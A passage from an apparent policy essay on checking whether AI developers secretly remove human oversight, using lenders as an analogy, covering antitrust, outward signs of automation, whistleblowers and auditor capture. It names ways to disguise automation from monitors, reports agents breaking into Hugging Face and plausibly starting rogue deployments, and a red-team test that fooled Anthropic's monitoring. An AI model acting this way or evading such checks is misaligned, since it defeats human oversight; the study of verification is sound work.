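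Developers that privately exchanged figures on their research automation could break competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can violate either one even if nobody fixes a price. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on a scheme that gave tractor suppliers in Britain detailed figures on each other's sales. Because the market was concentrated, the exchange reduced the uncertainty that would otherwise have kept the suppliers competing. An exchange of automation figures would be meant to reduce much the same kind of uncertainty among AI developers.

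Agreements about technology carry a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. An agreement to keep human reviewers would aim to increase safety, but it would still limit competition on cost and speed. A good motive might not be an adequate defense in an American court, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

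Guidance from American competition agencies, written for health care but widely used elsewhere, said they would normally accept a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed and none accounted for more than a quarter of any statistic. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. Monitoring an agreement on automation would instead require recent data on one named company, in an industry with few leading developers.

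A law requiring every developer to report the same figures would avoid much of this risk, because each developer would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. As with the lenders, the regulator could announce each month only whether each company had passed, and keep the details confidential, including who approved each large training run.

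## Inferring a rival's automation from its outward behaviour

Until a law forces the lenders to report, each can still apply to the other for a loan and time the answer. If a detailed refusal arrives two seconds later, nobody has read the application. The rival can't hide this evidence as long as it answers its customers. Outsiders can look for five signs:

| Sign | What it might look like at a lender | Innocent explanation | How to hide it |
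|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Answers within two seconds | A simple rule rejects incomplete forms | Add a timer |
| Activity at all hours | Refusals at 4 a.m. on a public holiday | A night shift, or staff abroad | Hold answers until morning |
| Volume per employee | 10,000 decisions a day from 20 reviewers | Contractors whom outsiders haven't counted | Take fewer applications or hire more people |
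| Regularity | Every answer arrives exactly on the minute | Software sends reviewed answers in batches | Vary the delays |
| Quality beyond human range | Almost no bad loans among doubtful applicants | Careful reviewers with a good model | Make some mistakes on purpose |

### How much a sign should change a rival's mind

A sign is strong evidence if most automated firms show it and few others do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

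odds after the sign = odds before × (share of automated firms with the sign / share of other firms with it)

Suppose a lender thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has dismissed its reviewers, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. It then observes a sign that 60 percent of automated firms show and only 3 percent of others do. The sign is 20 times as common among automated firms, so the odds rise to 5 and the probability to 83 percent.

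If automated firms add delays so that only 6 percent of them show the sign, the ratio falls to 2, and seeing the sign raises the probability of automation to only 33 percent. The lender also learns almost nothing from the sign's absence. A rival that doesn't show it now has a 19.5 percent chance of being automated, compared with 9 percent before the delays and the lender's initial estimate of 20 percent.

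A lender can multiply the likelihood ratios for several signs of automation only if the signs are independent among automated firms and also among non-automated firms. Instant answers and answers at 4 a.m. often come from the same program, so multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence that a firm is automated.

It is also hard to find out what share of each group shows a sign, because this requires a set of firms with known automation levels. Researchers who study automation from outside have often lacked such a set.

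### Orders that arrive faster than a person can react

*Low-latency trading* (Hasbrouck and Saar, 2013) studied order messages from the US stock exchange NASDAQ, timestamped to the millisecond, for 351 stocks in October 2007 and 399 in June 2008. When somebody offered a better price, the fastest traders responded within 2 to 3 milliseconds, whereas a person needs about 200.

The messages did not identify the traders, so Hasbrouck and Saar had to guess which messages belonged together. They linked a cancelled order to a new one of the same size and direction if the new one followed within 100 milliseconds. In one chain, an algorithm submitted and cancelled an order to sell 100 shares 142 times in 78 seconds. Activity in long chains closely tracked trading by high-frequency firms in a separate dataset in which NASDAQ had identified those firms. Few other studies of this kind have had such a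 check. Exchanges that require orders to be labelled as manual or automated could run a similar check if they trusted the labels.

Hasbrouck and Saar also found that messages bunched shortly after each full second. They attributed this to algorithms that check the market once a second while carrying out large orders for portfolio managers. The regularity was evidence only of automated execution, since a person had chosen what to buy. They suggested that the designers of these algorithms might not have known about the pattern and might remove it after reading the paper. A lender that publishes its method of detecting a rival's automation similarly risks prompting the rival to remove the pattern that the method relies on.

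### Dating the switch at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report each price change to a government database within a minute. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these prices to work out which stations had adopted pricing algorithms and when, which stations rarely disclose.

The working-paper version by Assad and colleagues (2021) covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018 and tracks three markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, the average size of the changes, and how long it took to respond to a rival. Assad and colleagues used a statistical test to find the week in which each marker changed most sharply at each station. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two markers came within four weeks of each other.

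The second marker was necessary because 13,133 stations, or 82 percent, had a significant break in at least one marker. Only 3,323 met the stricter test. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. An employee could easily respond within 54 minutes, so the evidence was the change in speed rather than the speed itself. A lender could likewise look for the week in which a rival began answering faster, even if a person could still answer that quickly.

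Some of the 3,323 stations may have been counted as adopters by coincidence. If a station's three markers had broken at unrelated, random dates during the three years, two of the dates would still have fallen within four weeks of each other about 15 percent of the time. But coincidental pairs would have been spread evenly over the period, and more than half of the adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017. A trade magazine reported that one company's pricing software had become available in Germany that summer, though the company later told the researchers that it had never been active there.

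Ordinary stations might also look automated because they were responding to an automated neighbour. This doesn't seem to have happened often, since only one station was ever classified as an adopter in about 390 of the nearly 1,300 two-station areas. The final paper indirectly supports the labels. It found that adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors, and in areas with two or three stations, only if all of them adopted, a pattern that random labels would be unlikely to produce.

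The method can't detect a station that adopted its algorithm before 2016, because the station's behaviour didn't change during the study. It also wouldn't detect a lender that automated its decisions from the day it opened.

### Sellers who shadow a price on Amazon

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, looked for sellers whose prices followed other sellers' prices. They recorded offers for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over two periods in 2014 and 2015, and compared each seller's prices with the lowest price, the second-lowest price and Amazon's own. They classified a seller as algorithmic if its prices had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of these and it had changed its price at least 20 times.

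Chen and colleagues identified 543 sellers as likely algorithm users because they had changed a price at least 20 times and their prices followed certain targets. They made up 2.4 percent of all sellers and 38 percent of those with at least 20 changes. With a minimum of ten changes, the count would have been 918. Chen and colleagues had no list of actual algorithm users, so they could not tell which number was closer to the truth. They would also have missed any algorithm that set prices without following these targets.

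In a trial by Chen and colleagues that checked Amazon pages every minute, 40 percent of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. Most of these were probably Amazon's systems briefly showing old prices, rather than the very fast automation they resembled. Chen and colleagues tested this by opening a seller account and changing their own prices. An outsider who times a lender's answers should similarly check that the delay comes from the lender and not from its email provider.

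### Chess moves that are too good

Chess programs play far better than people, so arbiters can look for cheating in the quality of a player's moves. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) gives formulas that estimate playing strength from the moves instead of the results. Regan later built a screening system on similar ideas.

Regan (2025) explains in *Prof. Regan's statistical system* that a good amateur chess player, rated 2100, would be expected to choose the move a chess program ranks first about 50 times in 100. Across ratings from 1400 to 2800, which span casual tournament players and world champions, the expected number ranges only from 39 to 61. The screening test scores every player on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A score of 70 should occur naturally once in 30,000 times. Official events produce nearly 100,000 scores a year, so about three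 honest players would reach 70 each year.

A high score therefore only leads to a second, slower test that accounts for how difficult each position was. Regan treats a result 2.5 standard deviations above expectation as strong support for other evidence, and would consider judging on statistics alone only at 5 standard deviations.

The 2006 world championship match showed the need for the second test. Veselin Topalov's team accused his opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, of cheating. In one game, over 80 percent of Kramnik's moves matched those of the best program of the time. ChessBase, a chess news site, reports that Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of the moves were forced and that the match rate was quite normal without them. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) lists other dangers of relying on agreement with a program, including choosing which games to examine after seeing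 them and running tests until one looks suspicious.

The chance that a flagged player is cheating also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about one in 10,000 players cheats in person and one in 50 online. If a test catches 99.9 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest players, the chance that a flagged player is a cheat is 9 percent in person and 95 percent online.

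The quality of the lenders' decisions is a poorer guide to automation than the quality of play is in chess, where any help from a program breaks the rules. The lenders' agreement allows a model to advise, so excellent decisions may come from a model alone or from a model and an attentive reviewer. Most applications may have an answer that any competent person or program would give, like Kramnik's forced moves. An outsider would also have to wait years to learn which loans went bad.

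### Telling AI agents from people on a website

AI agents that use websites type and move the mouse differently from people. Some paste text where a person would type it, or jump straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses such behaviour to distinguish seven agents from people and from each other. Cloudflare, a widely used protection service, blocked only one of the seven.

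These differences may not last. According to the software company TinyFish, the agents were not trying to imitate human movement. Its newsletter also describes another study in which features meant to disguise agents sometimes made them more conspicuous, because the false details contradicted each other. Detectors can also mistake people for agents. When the internet company Akamai tested its own detector, this tended to happen with people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. A loan reviewer who already knows which button to click would probably look much the same.

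A rival can't watch a lender's reviewers use their internal software. But if reviewers look up applicants on a credit agency's website, the agency could check whether a person or an AI agent was using each reviewer's account, though it would need a reason to share what it found.

### What outsiders can see of AI developers

Rivals can't directly test how automated an AI developer's research department is, so they have to rely on traces such as public code. Claude Code writes 4.5 percent of public commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Outsiders can count many of these commits because the tool adds a line naming itself as co-author unless the user turns this off. But public commits mostly show how Anthropic's customers work, and the figures about Anthropic's own code,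 including the 80 percent in the article's title, come from the company itself.

Chan and colleagues think third parties could start by estimating the number of researchers and the distribution of computing from public sources. They expect a fall in the number of researchers to suggest more automation. Outsiders could count names on papers and professional networking sites, but hiring can hide a rise in automation. For example, a developer's research staff might grow from 1,000 to 1,500 while its agents go from doing the work of 500 people to that of 6,000. Headcount would rise by half, but people's share of the work would fall from two-thirds to one-fifth.

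Job postings may reveal a change sooner than layoffs do, because a company usually stops replacing people who leave before it dismisses anyone. If a lender normally loses five reviewers a year and hasn't advertised for one in 18 months, its rival has reason to ask why. But vacancies also fall in a recession, and a company can leave an advertisement online for a job it doesn't intend to fill.

Computing capacity is harder to interpret. Outsiders can estimate a developer's total from chip purchases, power supplies and satellite images. More automation should increase the share that internal agents use, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips serve agents or customers. If an outsider estimates that customers use 40 to 60 percent of the capacity, and that training and experiments use 20 to 40 percent, internal agents could be using anything from nothing to 40 percent.

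### Why slowness proves nothing

A very short response time can rule out human review, but a long one does not prove that a person reviewed the decision. An answer that takes an hour could come from a careful reviewer, from one who left the file in a queue and then approved it unread, or from a program set to delay its answers. A lender that has kept its old logs could copy the delays of the reviewers it dismissed.

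How much a firm loses through this disguise depends on why it automated. A lender can delay thousands of decisions at once, so it would still decide 10,000 applications a day and save 20 salaries, losing only the customers who want an instant answer. A trading firm that waited 200 milliseconds while others responded in three would lose most of the trades its algorithm was built to win.

Timers also do not hide volume, so the review-time bound would still expose the lender unless it turned away three-quarters of its applicants or paid for more staff.

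The disguise can make cheating less profitable even when it fools the rival, as with soldiers who have to wait before approving a target. In the earlier repeated-game example, if the disguise cuts a cheat's earnings from 5 to 4 per period, the minimum detection probability needed to deter cheating falls from 11 to 5.6 percent.

This helps less with AI developers. A developer could hide its automation by releasing models at the old pace while running its research at full speed. It would lose some sales but keep its lead.

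### Accusing an honest rival

Suppose 20 of 100 lenders are automated and the sign is as reliable as in the first example. It would correctly flag 12 automated lenders and wrongly flag two or three honest ones. Once the automated lenders adapt to the test by adding delays, it would flag only one of them. It would still flag the same two or three honest lenders, which have no reason to think about the test.

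Repeated checks make false accusations more likely. If a lender checks its rival every week and each check has a 3 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest rival has a 79 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year, assuming the checks are independent. A lender that wants an excuse to dismiss its own reviewers could also try several measures and report only the worst. Choosing the measure and the threshold in advance would prevent this.

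A suspicious pattern, like a high score in chess screening, should lead to a closer examination before anyone imposes a penalty. The lenders could agree that such a pattern lets the regulator inspect the suspected lender's log for the days in question, and that both lenders keep their reviewers until the inspection is done. An honest lender could then clear itself if it had kept a complete log.

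## Insiders who report the secret removal of human oversight

A lender's staff know things that neither logs nor outside measurements can show. If the lender delays its answers to fool a rival, an engineer has to write the timer. A reviewer can see whether a colleague opens the files before approving them, and the engineer who connected the car dealers' software knows that those loans never reach the review queue. Insiders helped expose Cigna's 1.2-second refusals of insurance claims.

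However, insiders who know about a breach may not report it. Volkswagen engineers wrote the defeat device, but outsiders with portable equipment found the excess emissions.

### How often employees expose wrongdoing

The best-known evidence comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, who studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought it to light. In 64 cases it was the company's own management or board. The other 152 break down as follows:

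| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees rank first, but by a small margin. Their true share may be higher, since Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the others. The low figure for clients and competitors is discouraging for the lenders, because each wants to catch a competitor.

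More recent figures look better. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55 percent of the tips came from employees. Employee tips therefore exposed about a quarter of the cases. But nine in ten cases involved staff who stole from their employer or misused its resources, so the employer usually had reason to welcome the tip. A lender that has secretly dismissed its reviewers would have no such reason. Staff who bypassed formal channels most often told their direct supervisor, who in the lender's case may have carried out the dismissals.

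Neither source shows how likely an insider is to speak up, because both cover only frauds that somebody discovered.

### What happens as the number of insiders falls

Suppose n insiders know that a lender has removed its human oversight, and each reports it in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. (Earlier, p stood for the overall chance of detection.) The chance of at least one report is

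1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If p is 0.02, this chance is 64 percent with 50 insiders, 33 percent with 20 and 10 percent with 5. In the first repeated-game example, a patient lender stayed honest if the chance of discovery was at least 11 percent per period. If each period is a year, reaching that level would take at least six insiders. Automation therefore weakens this check as it removes the people who would notice.

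The dismissed reviewers are still potential witnesses, and they have less to lose. If a lender dismisses 15 of its 20 reviewers, and each of the 15 reports with probability 0.05, the chance of a report that year is 58 percent even though only five reviewers remain. If severance payments that depend on silence cut that probability to 0.005, the chance falls to 16 percent. Former staff's knowledge of the lender also soon goes out of date. A patient lender could cheat without dismissing anyone, by not replacing reviewers who leave.

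### Why insiders do not decide independently

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but people in the same office hear the same threats and work for the same managers. Suppose that at one lender in ten, each insider would report with probability 0.2, and that at the other nine nobody would. The average probability is still 0.02. Yet the chance that at least one of 50 insiders at a randomly chosen lender reports is only 10 percent, about the same as for five independent insiders who each report with probability 0.02.

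Whether an insider reports may also depend on what she expects other insiders to do. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential offender who chooses whom to abuse and potential victims who each know only about their own case. If the punishment is large compared with the gain from the offence, potential victims are more willing to accuse when they expect others to accuse. Their accusations may then reflect those expectations more than what happened, so reports can become almost worthless as evidence and offences can become common. A smaller punishment is one remedy. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result in a model that includes retaliation, when severe punishment depends on whether the accusations together make at least one offence likely. A lender that removed human review from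 one team at a time would create somewhat similar conditions, so an agreement that ends permanently after one proven breach might discourage the witnesses it needs.

### Retaliation, rewards and silence agreements

Reporting often damages an employee's career. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82 percent of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The whistleblower stayed unnamed in 37 percent of the employee cases.

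Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds and 14 percent of those in other industries. The health care figure rests on only 17 cases, but the difference remained after controls for regulation and for how hierarchical the industry was. Legal protection had no visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees who report fraud at listed companies, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 percent, though there were only 38 later cases.

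A company can also use money to keep insiders quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

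Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on people trying to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who led policy work on such systems, left that October and wrote that the company had increasingly limited what he could say in published research, according to another report in Fortune (2024).

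### When an inspection reveals who spoke

Anonymous hotlines offer little protection if only two or three people could have known what was reported. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, give the example of police patrols, where only an officer's partner sees what he does. Their analysis, published in 2019 as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, shows how an employer can silence such a witness without seeing her report.

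The employer threatens to punish the insider if inspectors come. If inspectors come only after a report, their arrival reveals that she reported. She therefore stays silent, no inspectors come, and the employer never has to carry out the threat.

The remedy is to inspect some employers that nobody has reported, and perhaps to leave some reports without an inspection. Let the regulator inspect with probability σ₁ after a report and σ₀ without one. Suppose the insider loses 10 if inspectors arrive after she kept quiet, because she looks like an accomplice, and nothing if she had reported. The employer adds a punishment r whenever inspectors arrive. She reports if her expected loss from doing so is no greater:

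σ₁r ≤ σ₀(10 + r), which gives r ≤ 10 / (σ₁/σ₀ − 1)

With σ₁ at 80 percent and σ₀ at 4 percent, any punishment above 0.53 silences the insider. If the regulator raises σ₀ to 40 percent, the employer has to threaten a punishment above 10 and carry it out after 40 percent of the periods in which she said nothing, which soon becomes expensive.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters for her decision. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise a regulator to start with a low ratio, so that people dare to complain, and then raise both probabilities in proportion. For example, a regulator could start by inspecting 20 percent of firms after a complaint and 10 percent without one, then move to 80 and 40 percent. It would then inspect many honest firms. Random checks of a lender's log, which a regulator needs anyway to catch empty review desks, would also make it somewhat harder for the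 lender to tell whether an insider had complained.

### Whether the law protects a report about human review

Laws that protect whistleblowers usually cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and cutting human review is often legal. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes a June 2024 open letter about retaliation at AI companies. The letter also argued that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks it raised were not yet regulated.

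| Law | Whom it protects | When a cut in human review is reportable |
|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | If it breaks the AI Act, data protection law or another EU law on the directive's list |
| California's SB 53 | Staff of frontier AI developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | If it creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or breaks the developer's published safety framework |
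| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | If it breaks federal law, or the company fails to address a substantial and specific danger |

The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Most high-risk duties, including human oversight, only start in December 2027, so a reviewer at a European lender could hardly report her own dismissal as a breach of the AI Act today. She might have a case under the GDPR if the lender now makes decisions solely by machine without a legal basis. The directive also counts acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of EU rules as breaches, which seems to fit rubber-stamping once the oversight duty applies. If she suffers a disadvantage after reporting, her employer has to prove that it had another reason. A contract can't waive these rights.

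The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. It mainly serves people who work for providers of general-purpose AI models, so the reviewer would normally report to a national authority instead.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The Act requires them to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a developer would be in breach if its framework promised that people would approve large training runs and it then stopped requiring their approval. Without such a promise, an employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the change created a danger of catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't cover lenders, and its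 definition of a protected employee excludes most of a developer's engineers. California's general whistleblower law does protect those engineers if they report a violation of law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would protect more people than SB 53 and void agreements that waive its protections. Like SB 53, it offers no rewards. Rewards may matter more than protection, based on Dyck and colleagues' evidence.

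### Dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

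Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

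OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which does not specify the breach.

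Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the same is true of two earlier cases. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers and had annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his departure. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", KFGO reported.

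None of these people is known to have reported a secret removal of human review. The October dismissals still matter to a rival that wants to rely on such reports. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its staff have seen that contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal, and they don't know which statements OpenAI considered unacceptable. SB 53 may not protect staff who speak to METR, because METR is a private organisation and the Act covers disclosures to officials and within the company.

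An evaluator could reduce the danger by interviewing 30 employees chosen at random, each for an hour. The developer would then have trouble working out which of them had talked.

### False and malicious reports

Some reports will be wrong. A reviewer may not know that her employer has moved the work to another office, a dismissed one may want revenge, and a rival lender could pay someone to lie. Among the employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample whose names became public, 29 percent had also sued for wrongful dismissal. The lawsuits gave them a reason to accuse the company, but could equally have resulted from their speaking up.

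Rewards do not seem to have increased frivolous claims by employees. Dyck and colleagues classed 37 percent of the lawsuits they screened in health care, where whistleblowers can earn rewards, as frivolous, compared with 58 percent elsewhere. However, these were shareholders' lawsuits, so they are only indirect evidence about employees' claims. The EU directive instead requires penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods.

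Even rare false reports add up in a large workforce. Suppose one lender in five has secretly removed its reviewers, each of its 50 insiders reports this with probability 0.02, and each of the 50 insiders at an honest lender makes a false report with probability 0.002. A lender with at least one report against it then has about a 63 percent chance of being guilty. But an insider can also say where to look. A regulator can check a claim like "Loans from car dealers skip the queue after 6 p.m." against the credit agency's records in an afternoon.

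### Insiders in a rival state

Arms control scholars use the term "societal verification" for citizens reporting their own government's violations. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. With a penalty like that, the chance that any one insider reports a violation may be close to zero, even if thousands of people know about it. A soldier who reported that her unit's drones now choose their own targets could face a treason charge, and she might have no independent court or newspaper in her country to turn to.

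Defectors can provide some of the missing information, but their claims are hard to check. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents on its weapons programmes and admitted much more about its biological weapons. A few years later another Iraqi, known as Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States cited his claims to justify the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted he had made them up.

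Insiders will probably expose more breaches in a state with a free press and legal protection for whistleblowers than in a closed one. The more open state therefore has reason to demand other checks before it agrees to keep people in charge of its weapons.

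## Auditors who are paid by those they audit

Insiders risk their jobs by reporting a breach. Outside auditors are paid to look for breaches, but the company they examine usually chooses them and pays their fee. An accounting firm hired to attest that a lender's staff review loans knows it may lose the contract if its letter is unfavourable. An experiment in India measured how much this arrangement distorts audits and how much audits improve without it.

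### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report them to the state's pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the board changed four things:

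1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
4. In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. Across all pollutants, the results were:

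| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a report of compliance was true | 66% | 92% |

The last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. Under the old system, a favourable report only raised the chance that a reading was within the limit from 56 to 66 percent, so a lender that received such a report about its rival would have learned very little.

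Under the old system, factories paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than the measurements cost at most factories. Many auditors therefore probably didn't take all the readings they reported. A verifier can apply the same test to a lender's auditor. If a proper check of 600 loans takes 100 hours and the auditor bills for 20, the auditor didn't check them properly.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new system, where factories could not dismiss them. A lack of skill can't explain the difference, because the same firms did the audits under both systems.

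Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28 percent. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because it falls by almost half if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

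The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. The blog gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a disingenuous baseline, arguing that independent auditors will unsurprisingly do better than ones the factories choose. That is a good reason not to expect equally large gains where auditors are already honest.

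### Enron, Wirecard and Brumadinho

In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. A strict audit therefore put both fees at risk. When an accounting specialist at Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for the company. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed in 2002. That year Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

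The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. According to the Financial Times, for some of those years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly whether the money was there. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. An auditor would make the same mistake by accepting a lender's own list of reviewers without asking the tax office how many people the lender employs.

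In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable four months earlier. Its engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, meaning the dam was only 9 percent stronger than the load required. Engineers often recommend a margin of at least 30 percent. In an email, one of the subsidiary's engineers predicted that the mine's owner, Vale, would press them to sign. Prosecutors allege that Vale had already replaced a firm that refused to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

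These cases call for different remedies, and an audit can also fail because the auditor honestly answers too narrow a question:

| Failure | What it would look like at a lender | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The auditor notices four-second approvals and keeps quiet | Compare its reports on clients that can dismiss it with those on clients that can't |
| Incompetence | The auditor accepts a false staff list | Give it records with known faults |
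| Narrow mandate | The auditor confirms that signatures are genuine, because the lender asked for nothing else | Read the contract |

Andersen and TÜV SÜD look mostly like cases of capture. EY's failure looks more like carelessness, although an auditor that fears losing a client also has a reason not to look closely. Changing who pays the auditor would not widen a narrow mandate. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model could speed up AI research, and stated that its summary did not cover whether the model follows its intended goals. That caveat was meant to keep readers from taking the summary as a general approval.

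### METR's access to four developers

METR does not accept payment from AI developers. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. The report mainly examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

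A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also checked the researcher's notes. This test provided much stronger evidence than a staff survey because the researcher tried to defeat the safeguard and recorded what happened. But it covered only the software and did not establish how carefully Anthropic's employees read the alerts they received.

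An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on a developer. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. A developer can punish an unfavourable report by refusing access next time, much as a factory in Gujarat could hire a different auditor.

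### Evaluators who work inside the company

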